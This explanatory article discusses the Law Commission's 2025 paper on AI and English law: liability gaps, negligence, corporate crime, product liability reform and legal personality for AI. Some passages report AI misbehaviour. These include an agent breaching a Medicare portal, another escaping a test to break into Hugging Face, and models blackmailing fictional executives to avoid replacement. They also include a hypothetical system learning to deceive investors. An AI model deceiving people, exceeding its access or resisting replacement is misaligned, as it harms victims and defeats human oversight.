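# The Law Commission's 2025 paper "AI and the Law" and the question of legal personality for AI

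## What the Law Commission published and what it said

The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025) is a discussion paper on the difficulties that artificial intelligence (AI) raises for the law of England and Wales. The Commission, an independent public body that advises on law reform, published it on 31 July 2025. A central concern is that an AI system working with little human direction could cause harm for which no human or company is legally responsible. The paper closes by briefly discussing whether to give some AI systems legal personality, so that an injured person could sue the system itself. The Commission called this option "perhaps radical" and did not recommend it. The paper makes no recommendations at all, which is unusual for the Commission.

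### The Commission and its papers

Parliament set up the Law Commission in 1965 to promote law reform. According to its *Annual Report 2025-26* (2026), the Commission has a chair, four other commissioners who each look after one area of law, and 83 staff. The Ministry of Justice provides the Commission's core funding but has no part in the commissioners' judgement.

The Law Commission's *How we work* sets out the stages of an ordinary project. The Commission usually agrees terms of reference with the government, studies the area, and issues a consultation paper that describes the existing law, its defects and the arguments for and against possible solutions. Anyone may respond. The Commission then analyses the responses and sends the government a final report with its recommendations and, where necessary, a draft Bill. Only Parliament or the Senedd (the Welsh parliament) can put the recommendations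 into law. Under a protocol that the government and the Commission agreed in 2010, the responsible minister must give an interim response within six months of a report and a final one within a year.

Governments often do what the Law Commission recommends, so a recommendation from it on AI personality would have been significant. By 31 March 2026 it had published 262 law reform reports. It counted 171 as implemented at least in part, including some where the work is still under way, and 31 as rejected. Its 2022 report on self-driving vehicles, written with the Scottish Law Commission, led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

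*AI and the Law* makes no proposals for reform because, the Law Commission said, it is "intentionally high-level" and less detailed than the Commission's usual publications. Its stated purpose was to raise awareness and start a wider discussion, as a step towards finding the areas of law most in need of change. The Commission's annual report groups it with scoping papers, which test how far a problem extends and whether law reform might solve it. Scoping papers are often shorter and quicker to produce than full reports, and they can lead to a full project. The 2010 protocol covers reports, so ministers have no deadline for responding to this paper.

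Laura Burgoyne (team manager), Michael Workman (lead lawyer) and Saiba Ahuja (research assistant) wrote the paper, with contributions from other staff. Workman was on secondment from the law firm Steptoe, which describes him as a co-author. The paper has 23 pages of text and 109 endnotes, many of which cite academic writing that contains fuller arguments and actual proposals.

### Persons, liability and AI

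The Law Commission distinguishes natural persons, who are human beings, from legal persons, which are non-human entities, such as companies, that the law treats as persons. Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties in one's own name. Legal theorists often describe it as a bundle, which the Commission says usually includes owning property, acquiring rights and owing obligations, entering contracts, and suing and being sued. The bundle can differ between kinds of person, so a company can own property and sue but cannot marry.

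Liability means being answerable in law, and it is mainly either civil or criminal. In a civil case, one person claims against another, usually for compensation, and must prove the claim on the balance of probabilities, meaning it is more likely true than not. In a criminal case, a prosecutor seeks a conviction and punishment and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Most crimes also require a particular state of mind, such as knowledge or intent. AI systems currently have no legal personality, so nobody can sue or prosecute them. Anyone who wants redress has to seek it from a natural or legal person connected with the system.

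The Commission took its definition of AI from an expert group of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) rather than enter the long debate about what intelligence is. The group defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works out, from the input it receives, how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect a physical or virtual environment. The system's objectives may be explicit or implicit, and systems vary in how autonomous and adaptive they are after deployment. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 and the European Union's AI Act define an AI system in very similar terms.

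Most of the legal discussion concerns three features of modern AI, including autonomy and adaptiveness. Autonomy is the ability to achieve objectives with little or no human input, control or oversight. The Commission's example was AlphaGo, a program that beat professional players of the board game Go. It chose its own moves, though a human had to place the stones. Adaptiveness is the ability to learn and so change outputs over time. AlphaGo learned strategies that its developers had not taught it, and one of its moves looked like a blunder to expert observers until it helped win the game.

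That example blurs the difference between learning during training, which is largely how AlphaGo learned, and adaptiveness after deployment, which the OECD definition refers to. The difference matters for liability. A developer can test the exact version customers will receive if the system has stopped learning, but a system that keeps learning may change after its last test, and its developer then has a better excuse for not foreseeing what it did.

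Opacity, the remaining feature, is the difficulty of explaining why a system produced a given output. Some of it comes from secrecy. In *State v Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected a challenge by a man whose sentence was based partly on a reoffending score from COMPAS, a program whose developers kept its method a trade secret. But publishing every detail would not remove the problem, because a modern AI model is an enormous mathematical function, and even its designers may be unable to trace an output to a reason. The Commission noted that some academics see a double standard here, since nobody explains a person's conduct by inspecting neurons either. Their objection has some force, but a person can answer questions in a witness box, and the Commission doubted that an AI model's account of its own output is reliable.

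### The course of the paper

The introduction describes the benefits and risks of AI and explains why legal uncertainty matters economically. Insurance is harder to obtain when it is unclear who would be liable. Projects may stall without it, and if they go ahead uninsured, injured people may go uncompensated or depend on public money.

"AI and the Law" then gives a short primer on the technology. Older AI systems applied rules that people had written, and the same input gave the same output. Machine learning systems learn from data how to perform a task, which makes them more capable and harder to predict. The primer also explains that many businesses can be involved in one product because a few developers build large general models, which other firms train further and put into their own products.

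In mid-2025, the Commission's main example of an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out a multi-step task with little or no human input, was one that plans and books a holiday. By autumn 2026, several US senators from both parties were pressing for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models, in part to combat cyberattacks by "rogue AI agents", according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

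The longest part of the paper concerns autonomy and adaptiveness. It introduces "liability gaps", the Commission's term for situations in which no natural or legal person is liable for harm that an AI system causes. The Commission looked for such gaps in the rules on causation and on a defendant's state of mind, and in the industry's long supply chains. Its examples included a household robot that injures an infant and an AI system that sends false statements to investors. It found that autonomy and adaptiveness can create gaps but do not always do so, and that existing law may be adequate. The Commission added that a gap is not necessarily a defect, since people and companies already cause plenty of harm for which there is no remedy. It thought the question to ask was whether a particular gap is unsatisfactory, given the purposes of civil and criminal liability.

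The paper then discussed public law, the rules on how public authorities use their powers. An official deciding a spousal visa application must consider the applicant's relationship status and ignore their hair colour. If someone challenges the decision, the official can say which factors counted. If an AI system made the decision, or produced an output the official relied on, it may be impossible to establish that hair colour played no part, or to give adequate reasons where the law requires them. Human oversight only partly helps, because people who supervise a reliable machine tend to stop checking it; the Commission pointed to lawyers who had relied in court on fictitious cases generated by a language model. It also raised the opposite worry, that a doctor who overrides a system with a better diagnostic record might be the one in breach of duty. It described copyright disputes over training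 data, and the difficulty of getting people's informed consent to a use of their personal data that nobody can explain to them. As an example of bias, it cited a US healthcare algorithm that used past spending as a measure of medical need and so identified too few very sick Black patients. Researchers could find that fault because they knew which measures the algorithm used, which they might not know with an opaque system. A 2026 report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, similarly found that opacity increases the likelihood of harm and that gaps in regulation will leave some people without redress.

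### The pages on legal personality

The final part, on legal personality, takes up about two of the 23 pages. The Law Commission explained in the introduction that it included this part because many of the legal issues "arise, partly, because AI does not have legal personality". The word "partly" matters, because a thing's lack of legal personality causes difficulty only when the thing is also autonomous, adaptive and opaque enough that its behaviour is hard to attribute to anyone. A ladder has no legal personality either, but someone injured by a defective one can usually bring a claim against whoever made or sold it.

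The Commission observed that legal systems create legal personality and can extend it, as they have in some form to temples in India and a river in New Zealand. It also mentioned a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robots and the "citizenship" that Saudi Arabia gave that year to a robot called Sophia, which some commentators saw as publicity. It then asked what the arguments are for and against giving AI systems personality, which systems would qualify, and what rights and duties they should have. It briefly listed arguments for, such as filling liability gaps, and against, such as the danger of creating "liability shields" for developers. It thought a spam filter was an unlikely candidate for personality and an AI agent a harder case. Theorists have suggested autonomy, awareness and intentionality as tests, but the Commission did not choose among them or say where to draw the line.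 It also left open whether AI systems should have owners, as companies have shareholders, and whether those owners should have limited liability.

"AI and the Law" reaches modest conclusions. The Law Commission wrote that it was "not clear presently" that any AI system was advanced enough to warrant legal personality, but that the option was "likely increasingly to be considered", depending on the pace of development. It said legal personality might offer "a streamlined solution to the immediate problem of liability", but would raise numerous issues of its own, and legal questions would remain even after its adoption. The Commission was predicting debate about the option, without predicting or endorsing reform. A system's sophistication is also a less obvious test than the Commission made it sound, since a company has legal personality without any awareness of its own.

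### The headlines

The legal press led with those two pages. Artificial Lawyer published *Should AI Be Granted ‘Legal Personality’?* (2025) on the day the Commission's paper came out. Legal Futures ran *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*, and Legal Cheek ran *Should AI be given legal personhood?* above the words "No legal status… for now". New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), subtitled "more personality needed?", opened by saying that the Commission "has floated the idea". By October, Airmic (2025), an association for risk managers, was describing "a radical potential solution" that would allow people to sue AI systems and hold them liable.

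None of this was false, and Legal Futures, Legal Cheek and the New Law Journal all told their readers that the paper made no specific proposals. But someone who read only the headlines would have thought that the paper's closing idea was its main subject, and that "raises" or "floats" meant a first step towards legislation. MLex's *UK Law Commission highlights AI's impact on law, potential remedies* (2025) was more balanced. It stressed liability, insurance, opacity and reliance on AI, and noted that the Commission's papers typically contain proposals. The law firm Burges Salmon also stated that this one proposed no reforms.

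The Commission's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence and the Law*, does not mention legal personality. In it, the Commission lists autonomy and adaptiveness, reliance on AI, and training data as the themes, and expects AI to feature increasingly in its projects. Two projects in the programme the Commission launched in September 2025 bear directly on the paper's subject. One concerns automated decision-making in the public sector. The other concerns product liability, the law on compensation for harm from defective goods, and led to a consultation paper, *Product liability*, on 8 October 2026.

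## How harm by an autonomous AI system could leave nobody liable

A liability gap arises when an AI system causes harm for which no human or company is liable. Difficulty of proof can leave the victim in the same position even when somebody was at fault. In 2025 the Law Commission tested English law against several hypothetical cases, three of which show where a claim or prosecution is most likely to fail. Judges, lawyers and the Commission have since offered answers that do not involve giving AI legal personality.

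### The robot and the infant

Negligence is the civil wrong of causing harm by breaching a duty to take reasonable care. The claimant must show that the defendant owed them such a duty and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that harm of that kind was reasonably foreseeable.

In the Law Commission's example, a company sells a domestic robot that cleans and does minor repairs without human direction. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid hurting them. They followed every applicable standard, and the robot hurt nobody in an enormous number of tests. Then it injures an infant while cleaning a home, and nobody knows why. The system may have misclassified the infant as rubbish, or calculated that the home would stay cleaner if the infant could not make a mess.

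Duty of care is the easy part of a negligence claim to establish. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held that a manufacturer can owe a duty of care to a consumer who has no contract with it. A company that sells robots for use in homes should foresee that they could harm infants, so it can owe infants a duty too.

Foreseeability looks more promising for the defendants, who can point to all those tests. But even a very small risk can be reasonably foreseeable, and the claimant need not show that anyone could have predicted the exact mechanism. It may be enough that a machine moving around the same floor as an infant might foreseeably hurt the infant somehow. The Commission worried instead that, if everyone knows these systems behave unpredictably, all the harm they cause may be foreseeable, and the requirement would then no longer limit liability.

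The claim is more likely to fail on breach. The law only requires makers to take reasonable care, so those who took all reasonable precautions are not liable, even for harm they could foresee. Their test record does little to show that the harm was unforeseeable, but it is very good evidence that they took reasonable care.

Even if the parents discover a lapse, such as a skipped test with crawling infants, they must show that the injury would not have happened "but for" that lapse. This is hard when nobody knows what went wrong, because nobody can then say whether the test would have revealed the problem. The company might also argue that the robot's unpredicted behaviour was an intervening cause, a separate event that breaks the chain between the breach and the harm.

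### The false statements to investors

When an autonomous system causes harm, there may be no person with the guilty state of mind that most crimes require. Section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012 makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly make a false statement, either intending to induce someone to enter into certain financial agreements or being reckless about whether it will. The Law Commission imagined a company that lets an AI system handle all its communications with investors. The system learns that false claims about the company's products win more business, and it sends them without any employee reading the messages first.

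The company did not know about the false statements, because nobody there had seen them. To have been reckless, it must have been aware of a risk and unreasonably taken it. The company knew that the system was writing to investors, but if the company had developed and tested it carefully, it may have had good reason to think false statements very unlikely. In that case there may be no crime, although investors lost money because of the false statements.

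The Commission itself wrote that AI systems are well known to make things up, so directors who let a language model write to investors unchecked would struggle to say they were unaware of that risk. The example is more convincing if a system with a good record later learns to deceive, because the directors would then have a better excuse.

Prosecuting a company takes a further step because a company has no mind of its own, so the law has to attribute a human's to it. Under the rule in *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the human had to be the company's "directing mind and will". The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 made this easier for certain economic crimes by attributing to a company the offences its senior managers commit within their actual or apparent authority. When the Commission published its paper, Parliament was considering a Crime and Policing Bill that would extend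 the 2023 rule to all offences. The Bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm Reed Smith, and the extended rule, in section 250 of the Act, came into force on 29 June. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* explains that "senior manager" depends on a person's role rather than their title, and Brightmine's *What is the impact of the Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds that a company cannot defend itself by showing it had reasonable procedures to prevent the offence.

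This reform does not close the gap in the investor example. As Gateley's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* quotes it, section 250 applies where a senior manager "commits an offence", so a human must still have committed a crime. It would help a prosecutor if a sales director had found out about the false messages and let them continue, but not if nobody knew. The existing corporate offences of failing to prevent bribery and fraud have the same limit, because they require an employee or other associated person to have committed the underlying crime. Without making the system a legal person, Parliament could create a similar corporate offence of failing to prevent an AI system from doing what would be fraud if a human did it.

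### The diagnostic system and its suppliers

The Law Commission's medical example involves many possible defendants. A healthcare provider hires a company to build a diagnostic system. The company takes a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another business developed, and adapts it using data that a specialist firm helped to prepare. Another firm writes the surrounding software. The provider's doctors use the system, and a patient comes to harm.

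The provider very likely owes the patient a duty of care, but it may not have breached that duty if it used the system as intended and otherwise acted reasonably. It is much less clear whether the other businesses owe the patient a duty. Courts consider factors such as how closely connected a defendant is to the victim and how much power it had to prevent the harm. The provider could have stopped using the system at any time but had little influence over its design. The firm that prepared the data had no contact with patients, but its work may have affected the diagnosis.

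The patient may also have to prove why the system got the diagnosis wrong. That is likely to require expensive expert evidence, and the experts may need technical details that the developers protect as trade secrets. A patient with a good claim might be unable to afford to find out whom to sue.

The Commission did not conclude from these examples that the law was failing, and it pointed out that courts and Parliament have dealt with long supply chains since the ginger beer case. Some gaps in liability may also be acceptable. A driver who faints without warning and hits a pedestrian is not usually liable in negligence, and robot makers who took every reasonable precaution are in much the same position. Anyone who wants the law to make someone liable for the robot's harm has to explain why AI should be treated differently.

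### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's answer

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) is an expert body that issues non-binding statements on how English law applies to new technology. Its chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is Master of the Rolls and one of the country's most senior judges. On 7 July 2026 the UKJT published a legal statement on liability for AI harms, which concluded that existing private law can deal with most of them. English judges have adopted earlier UKJT statements, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, so this one is likely to carry weight in court.

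The UKJT knew the debate about legal personality when it drafted the statement. One of the drafters, Jacob Turner, wrote a book that the Law Commission cited on the arguments for and against the idea. Michael Workman, the lead lawyer on the Commission's paper, was among the experts consulted, according to LawtechUK, the UKJT's parent initiative. Yet the law firm HSF Kramer pointed out in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement* that the draft did not mention the Commission's "radical" option. The UKJT assumed that AI systems are not legal persons and asked which people and companies would be liable.

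Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because vicarious liability makes one person answer for a wrong committed by another, and a system that is not a legal person cannot commit a wrong. If a cleaning company's employee carelessly injures an infant, the company is liable even if it hired and trained that employee well. If the company instead sent a robot that caused the same injury, and had taken just as much care over it, vicarious liability would not apply. An employer is still vicariously liable when an employee uses AI negligently.

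Some defendants owe a stricter, "non-delegable" duty, which they cannot discharge by handing the work to someone else. The UKJT's example was an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UKJT's view that the trust could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps. The trust could then seek a contribution from the developer. Where the provider owes such a duty, this removes much of the difficulty from the Commission's medical example, because the patient can sue the trust and leave any dispute with suppliers to the trust.

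The UKJT also thought that courts could be flexible about causation. When several parties each breach a duty and contribute to a single harm, it may be impossible to show that the harm would not have happened without any one breach. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that a claimant may then need to prove only that a defendant's breach "materially contributed to the damage". Courts already use this approach in industrial disease and clinical negligence cases, and the UKJT saw no reason in principle not to use it for AI. Courts might also draw inferences against a company that failed to keep records of what its system did. But the claimant still has to prove a breach, so neither approach helps the infant if the robot's makers were careful.

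The UKJT distinguished between developers of narrow and general products. The developer of a tool for reading medical scans may owe patients a duty if it should have known that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to spot. The developer of a foundation model is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable uses, and a model with so many uses could easily have some that its developer couldn't foresee.

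Greater autonomy can strengthen a claim against a developer. The UKJT thought it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Pinsent Masons, another law firm, took this as the main message in *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) places the remark in the UKJT's discussion of intervening causes. On that reading, a company cannot usually avoid liability by arguing that its system acted independently, but the claimant must still show that the company was careless. This would reconcile the remark with the Commission's analysis of the robot, in which careful makers escape liability for a foreseeable injury. A&O Shearman notes that the UKJT also acknowledged that courts may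 find it difficult to impose liability at higher levels of autonomy without developing the law further.

The investors in the Commission's other example may have a civil claim even if no one committed a crime. The UKJT thought a court would probably treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presented the chatbot as speaking with its authority. The investors could then sue for negligent misstatement, which does not require proof that anyone knew the statements were false.

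If everyone was careful, the infant would bear the harm under the UKJT's approach. Freshfields quotes the UKJT as saying that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The main exception the UKJT gave was product liability.

### The robot as a defective product

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, a producer is strictly liable if a defective product causes injury or some kinds of property damage. The claimant does not have to prove fault, so careful testing is not in itself a defence. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are generally entitled to expect.

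The infant therefore has a better claim under the Act than in negligence. The robot is a physical product, and most people would expect a cleaning robot not to injure a child. But the family must still prove a defect, and courts have not settled which factors determine how much safety people are entitled to expect. The company might reply that no product is perfectly safe, and that its robot was safer than any other. Courts also judge safety as at the time of supply and without hindsight, as Legal 500's *The Evolving Landscape of Product Liability Across the UK and EU* explains. If the robot was safe on delivery and learned the dangerous behaviour in the home, it may not count as defective. The Law Commission's *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025) identified this as a way emerging technologies could cause harm for which no claim is available.

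People harmed by stand-alone software are in a weaker position still, because the 1987 Act probably does not cover it. If an AI app miscalculated the dose of an infant's medicine, the injury could be as serious as the one the robot caused, but the parents would have to prove negligence because the program did not come inside a machine. Tom Whittaker, a Burges Salmon lawyer who was in the UKJT's expert group, acknowledges in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that this gap may require legislation.

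The Law Commission's consultation paper of October 2026 proposed such legislation. The legislation would count software and AI systems as products, whether they are downloaded or come inside a physical object, much as the EU's new Product Liability Directive does. Online marketplaces and companies that store and dispatch goods for others could also be liable. In cases of exceptional evidential difficulty, the court would presume that the product was defective unless the defendant proved otherwise.

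The parents with the medicine app would then have a claim without proof of fault. The family with the robot could ask the court to presume a defect because nobody can explain what the system did. If the court agreed, the company would have to show that its robot was not defective. Whether the court agreed would depend largely on how it defined exceptional difficulty. The Commission would also keep the existing defences, with updates for digital products. These changes would not help the investors, because neither the Act nor the Commission's main proposals cover purely financial loss.

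These proposals are provisional. The consultation closes on 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish its final recommendations late that year. But by making companies liable, the proposals address the robot case much more directly than the two pages on legal personality did.

### Self-driving vehicles

Parliament has already addressed this problem for self-driving vehicles. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must compensate the victim. The victim does not have to show that anyone was careless or explain why the software failed. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

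The European think tank interface notes that under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", is not criminally liable for the way the vehicle drives itself. Instead, an authorised company must be responsible for how each self-driving vehicle drives, and regulators can penalise a company that fails in its duties.

A similar scheme would work for the domestic robot, but it would require a new insurance obligation. Motor insurance was compulsory long before cars could drive themselves, so Parliament was able to add to an existing system. Owners of household robots do not have to insure them, and for general-purpose software it would be hard even to decide which risks to insure.

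### A real case

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach" (November 2026), the government was not told until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The responsible company was easy to identify in the Australian case because the agent was OpenAI's, whereas the medical example involved several suppliers. The same was true when another OpenAI agent escaped a controlled test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face without direct human instruction, as the law firm Penningtons describes in *AI liability enters the real world*. The delay in the Australian case was the more serious problem, because people cannot claim for a breach they have not heard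 about. Making the agent a legal person would not have informed them any sooner. If they did sue, they would also need to show a loss the law compensates.

Criminal liability would be harder to establish. In England, unauthorised access to a computer is an offence only if the person responsible knows it is unauthorised. If nobody at a company intended or knew about its agent's intrusion, a prosecutor would face the same problem as in the investor example.

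### The Joint Committee's objection

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was much less satisfied with existing law than the UKJT. In September 2026, it warned of gaps in redress and called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It also thought large developers had far too much freedom to pass liability to the businesses and public bodies that use their systems, although those organisations often have fewer resources and are not best placed to prevent harm.

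The two bodies were partly describing different things. The UKJT considered how courts would apply private law to harm that nobody intended. It left out data protection and public authorities' use of AI, both of which are very important to human rights. It also expected businesses to settle most questions of liability between themselves by contract, a freedom that worried the Committee. Few AI cases have reached the English courts, so the UKJT's confidence still rests largely on prediction. A legal right is also of limited use to someone who does not know that AI was involved or cannot afford an expert.

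The Committee asked for an AI Bill and a new regulator. Its 20 recommendations included duties of due diligence for developers and those who deploy their systems, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The government's reply was due in mid-November. It had separately promised, in its budget of 28 October, to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, building on the Law Commission's product liability review. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, called this the first formal pledge by a British government to examine that question, and noted that ministers had not said whether they meant civil liability, new statutory duties for software vendors, or both.

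## What legal personality does for companies, and what it would do for AI

Anyone can create a legal person in England by registering a company. The founders send a name, an address, and details of the shareholders and directors to Companies House, the government registrar. When the registrar issues a certificate, the company comes into existence and can own property and owe debts in its own name. If it cannot pay its debts, the shareholders lose only what they invested or agreed to invest. A private company needs no minimum capital, so that may be only £1.

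The Law Commission noted that one judge called limited liability a "privilege", and it comes with conditions. A company must disclose its directors and the "people with significant control" over it, who include anyone controlling more than 25% of the shares. It must also file annual accounts. A supplier can check the accounts before giving credit, and ask for payment in advance if they look weak.

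The leading case on the separation of company and owner is *Salomon v Salomon* (1897). Aron Salomon, a boot manufacturer, sold his business to a company in which he held all but six of the shares, and relatives held the other six. The company failed, and its liquidator tried to make Salomon pay its debts. The House of Lords held that he was not liable because the debts belonged to the company, even though he owned and controlled it.

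Courts rarely disregard a company's separate personality. The UK Supreme Court's *Prest v Petrodel Resources Limited and others* (2013) arose from a divorce in which a judge ordered Michael Prest to pay his wife £17.5 million. Companies he controlled owned seven properties that she wanted in part payment, and the judge found that he used the group as his "money box". The Supreme Court still would not disregard the companies' separate personality. Lord Sumption, in remarks quoted by New Law Journal, confined that power to cases where someone deliberately evades an existing legal obligation by interposing a company under their control, which Prest had not done. His wife won instead because the companies held the properties on trust for him, according to UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2013).

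A developer that sets up an AI person before any accident has no existing obligation to the future victim, so it is not evading one. Lord Sumption also discussed *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), in which the Court of Appeal held that judges cannot ignore a company's separate personality merely because justice seems to require it. If Parliament gave AI systems the same kind of personality, courts would probably respect it, even when that left a victim without compensation. But company law does not excuse people from their own wrongs, so a developer would remain liable for its own carelessness unless the new legislation changed that.

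### A temple and a river

The Law Commission also cited two legal persons that are not companies. In *Bumper Development v Commissioner of Police* (1991), a Canadian company had bought a bronze of the Hindu god Shiva that came from a ruined temple in Tamil Nadu. Police seized the bronze in London, and the temple claimed it. Indian law treated the temple as a legal person, so the Court of Appeal let it sue in England through a human representative, and the temple won.

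That case might matter for AI in a way the Commission did not mention. If another country made AI systems legal persons, an English court might have to recognise them whatever Parliament thought of the idea. In June 2026 Argentina's president, Javier Milei, outlined a plan for "non-human corporations", according to Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*

New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, as part of a settlement of Māori claims. Two people act on the river's behalf, one nominated by the Crown and one by the Māori groups with interests in it.

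These examples show that a legal person needs neither a mind nor shareholders. They are weaker precedents for making an AI system liable, because the temple and the river have legal personality mainly so that somebody can protect their interests, whereas the usual reason for giving it to an AI system is so that other people can sue it.

### A legal person that acts for itself

Companies, temples and rivers all act through humans. Every English company must have at least one human director. An AI system would make its own decisions, possibly with nobody directing it.

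Much of the analogy holds despite this difference. Owning a bank account, owing a debt and being the defendant in a lawsuit do not require a human mind or body. But company law still relies on humans. A fine influences a company because its managers fear for their jobs and its shareholders dislike losing money. In criminal cases, courts also look for a human with a guilty mind, and in the example of the false statements to investors there might be none. If the AI system were the defendant, the court would have to decide whether the system itself knew the statements were false, and there is no settled test for that.

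The exception in *Prest* also depends on somebody controlling the company and misusing it. If an AI system really acts alone, there may be nobody behind it for the court to reach.

### The Law Commission's reasons

The Law Commission gave three reasons for AI personality. The most obvious was that it could fill liability gaps, and in one respect this argument is stronger than the Commission made it sound. A robot might mistake an infant for rubbish and injure it, although the robot's makers took every reasonable precaution. A human cleaner who made the same mistake would plainly be careless. If the robot were a legal person and a court held it to a human standard, the family could prove a breach of duty, which they could not do against the makers.

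Once the robot could commit a wrong, a court might also treat it like an employee and hold the cleaning company that used it vicariously liable. This would give the family a defendant with money. But Parliament could get the same result more directly by making companies liable for their robots as they are for their staff.

The Commission also suggested that developers might innovate more if the law separated them from liability for their systems. But they can already trade through companies, and their investors already have limited liability. Legal personality for AI would extend that protection to the company that developed the system, at the expense of anyone the system hurts. One defence of limited liability is that people who deal with a company can allow for the risk. A bank can demand security or charge more interest, but an infant hurt by an AI system at home has no way to protect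 itself in advance.

The remaining reason was that AI systems might develop more safely if they could be held liable themselves, because they would have an incentive to avoid liability. This works only if the prospect of losing money or being shut down affects the system's behavior. A fine would not deter a robot trained only to keep floors clean. A system that does respond to such penalties might hide the harm instead of preventing it. The Commission's paper described a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic tested 16 models in a simulated business. Some models blackmailed fictional executives when the models faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, even after express instructions not to.

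Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, have a more developed argument about incentives. They expect that AI companies, if successful, will build systems that carry out long-term plans in pursuit of goals humans do not want, and they fear that the resulting conflict could become violent. They would give such systems basic private law rights, such as the right to own property and make contracts. A system that can earn money by trading with people has a reason to avoid conflict, and it has something a court can take away. *AI Rights for Human Safety* presents these rights as a prerequisite for further regulation. The argument works only while a system gains more from trade than it could get by force or deception, and a very capable system might not need to trade.

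The Law Commission raised the danger of liability shields and the complexity of giving AI systems assets as arguments against personality. A bank could open an account in an AI system's name if the law allowed it, but it is harder to make sure that the money is still there when somebody is hurt. Academic critics of AI personality have pointed to the International Tin Council, a body through which governments tried to support the price of tin. English law gave it the legal capacities of a company. When the price collapsed in 1985, the Council could not pay its debts, and in 1989 the House of Lords held that the member governments did not have to pay them.

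### A £2 million injury

An example with invented figures shows how the same thing could happen with AI. A company owns a cleaning robot whose AI system is a legal person holding £50,000 that the company put in. The robot injures an infant, and a court orders the system to pay £2 million for lifelong care. The family gets at most £50,000. The company loses only the money it put in, and the family and public services bear the remaining cost of at least £1.95 million.

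The owner also has too little reason to prevent the injury. Suppose the injury has a one in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and a £500 annual inspection would remove the risk. The inspection is worth paying for, because it prevents an average of £2,000 of harm a year. But the owner can lose only £50,000, so the risk costs it an average of £50 a year, and it saves money by skipping the inspection.

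If the law required £2 million of insurance cover, the insurer would pay the family in full. It would have to charge at least £2,000 a year for a robot without inspections, but if it could check that inspections take place, it could offer a discount large enough to make them worthwhile. These benefits come from the insurance, and the AI system's legal personality adds very little. Parliament could require the owner to buy the same policy while still treating the robot as property, as it does with cars.

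Suppose there is no insurance, and the owner has 40 robots and £2 million of assets. The family can recover the full award if the owner runs the robots itself, but at most £50,000 if it makes each robot's system a separate legal person and divides the assets equally among them. A business can already do something similar with subsidiaries, but each one needs a human director and must file accounts.

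AI persons could make this much cheaper. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper in which Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues that owners could create them at almost no cost and divide their activities among many, each with very little capital. Rules about how much capital each one must hold would then become ineffective.

Insurance is also less reliable when many AI persons run on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 robots, each with its own one-in-1,000 chance of causing a £2 million injury in a given year. The insurer can plan for about ten claims a year, costing £20 million. Suppose instead that the robots share a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a faulty update that makes all of them cause such an injury. The average annual cost is still £20 million, but the insurer would pay nothing in nearly every year and £20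 billion in a year when the faulty update occurred.

Insurance regulators may not require anyone to prepare for that year. Under the standard that Zucca discusses, an insurer needs enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of surviving, which roughly means surviving every year except the worst one in 200. The faulty update is rarer than that, so the insurer could meet the standard without holding any capital against it, and would have little reason to reward a developer for preventing it.

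According to Zucca, limited liability for AI entities could be compatible with proper care if the law added together the liabilities of entities under common control, made developers liable for defects in their models, and required developers to hold capital to pay claims. These conditions are demanding, and the rules on developers would protect victims even if AI systems had no legal personality. The Law Commission's product liability proposals go some way towards such rules.

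### What Parliament would have to decide

A statute would first have to say which AI systems qualify for legal personality. The Law Commission listed autonomy, awareness and intentionality as possible tests, but they suit different purposes. Autonomy is relevant to liability, because gaps in liability are more likely when nobody directs the system. Awareness matters more if the aim is to protect the system for its own sake, and intentionality would matter for crimes that require intent. Businesses would also be tempted to game any threshold. If passing the test brought limited liability, a company might give a simple tool just enough autonomy to pass.

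Company law avoids this problem because a company only has to register. In *Robot Rules* (2019), Jacob Turner suggested that a scheme for AI personality would need some form of registration or verifiable identification. He thought personality could be an elegant way to assign responsibility, and he also wanted AI persons to be able to hold assets.

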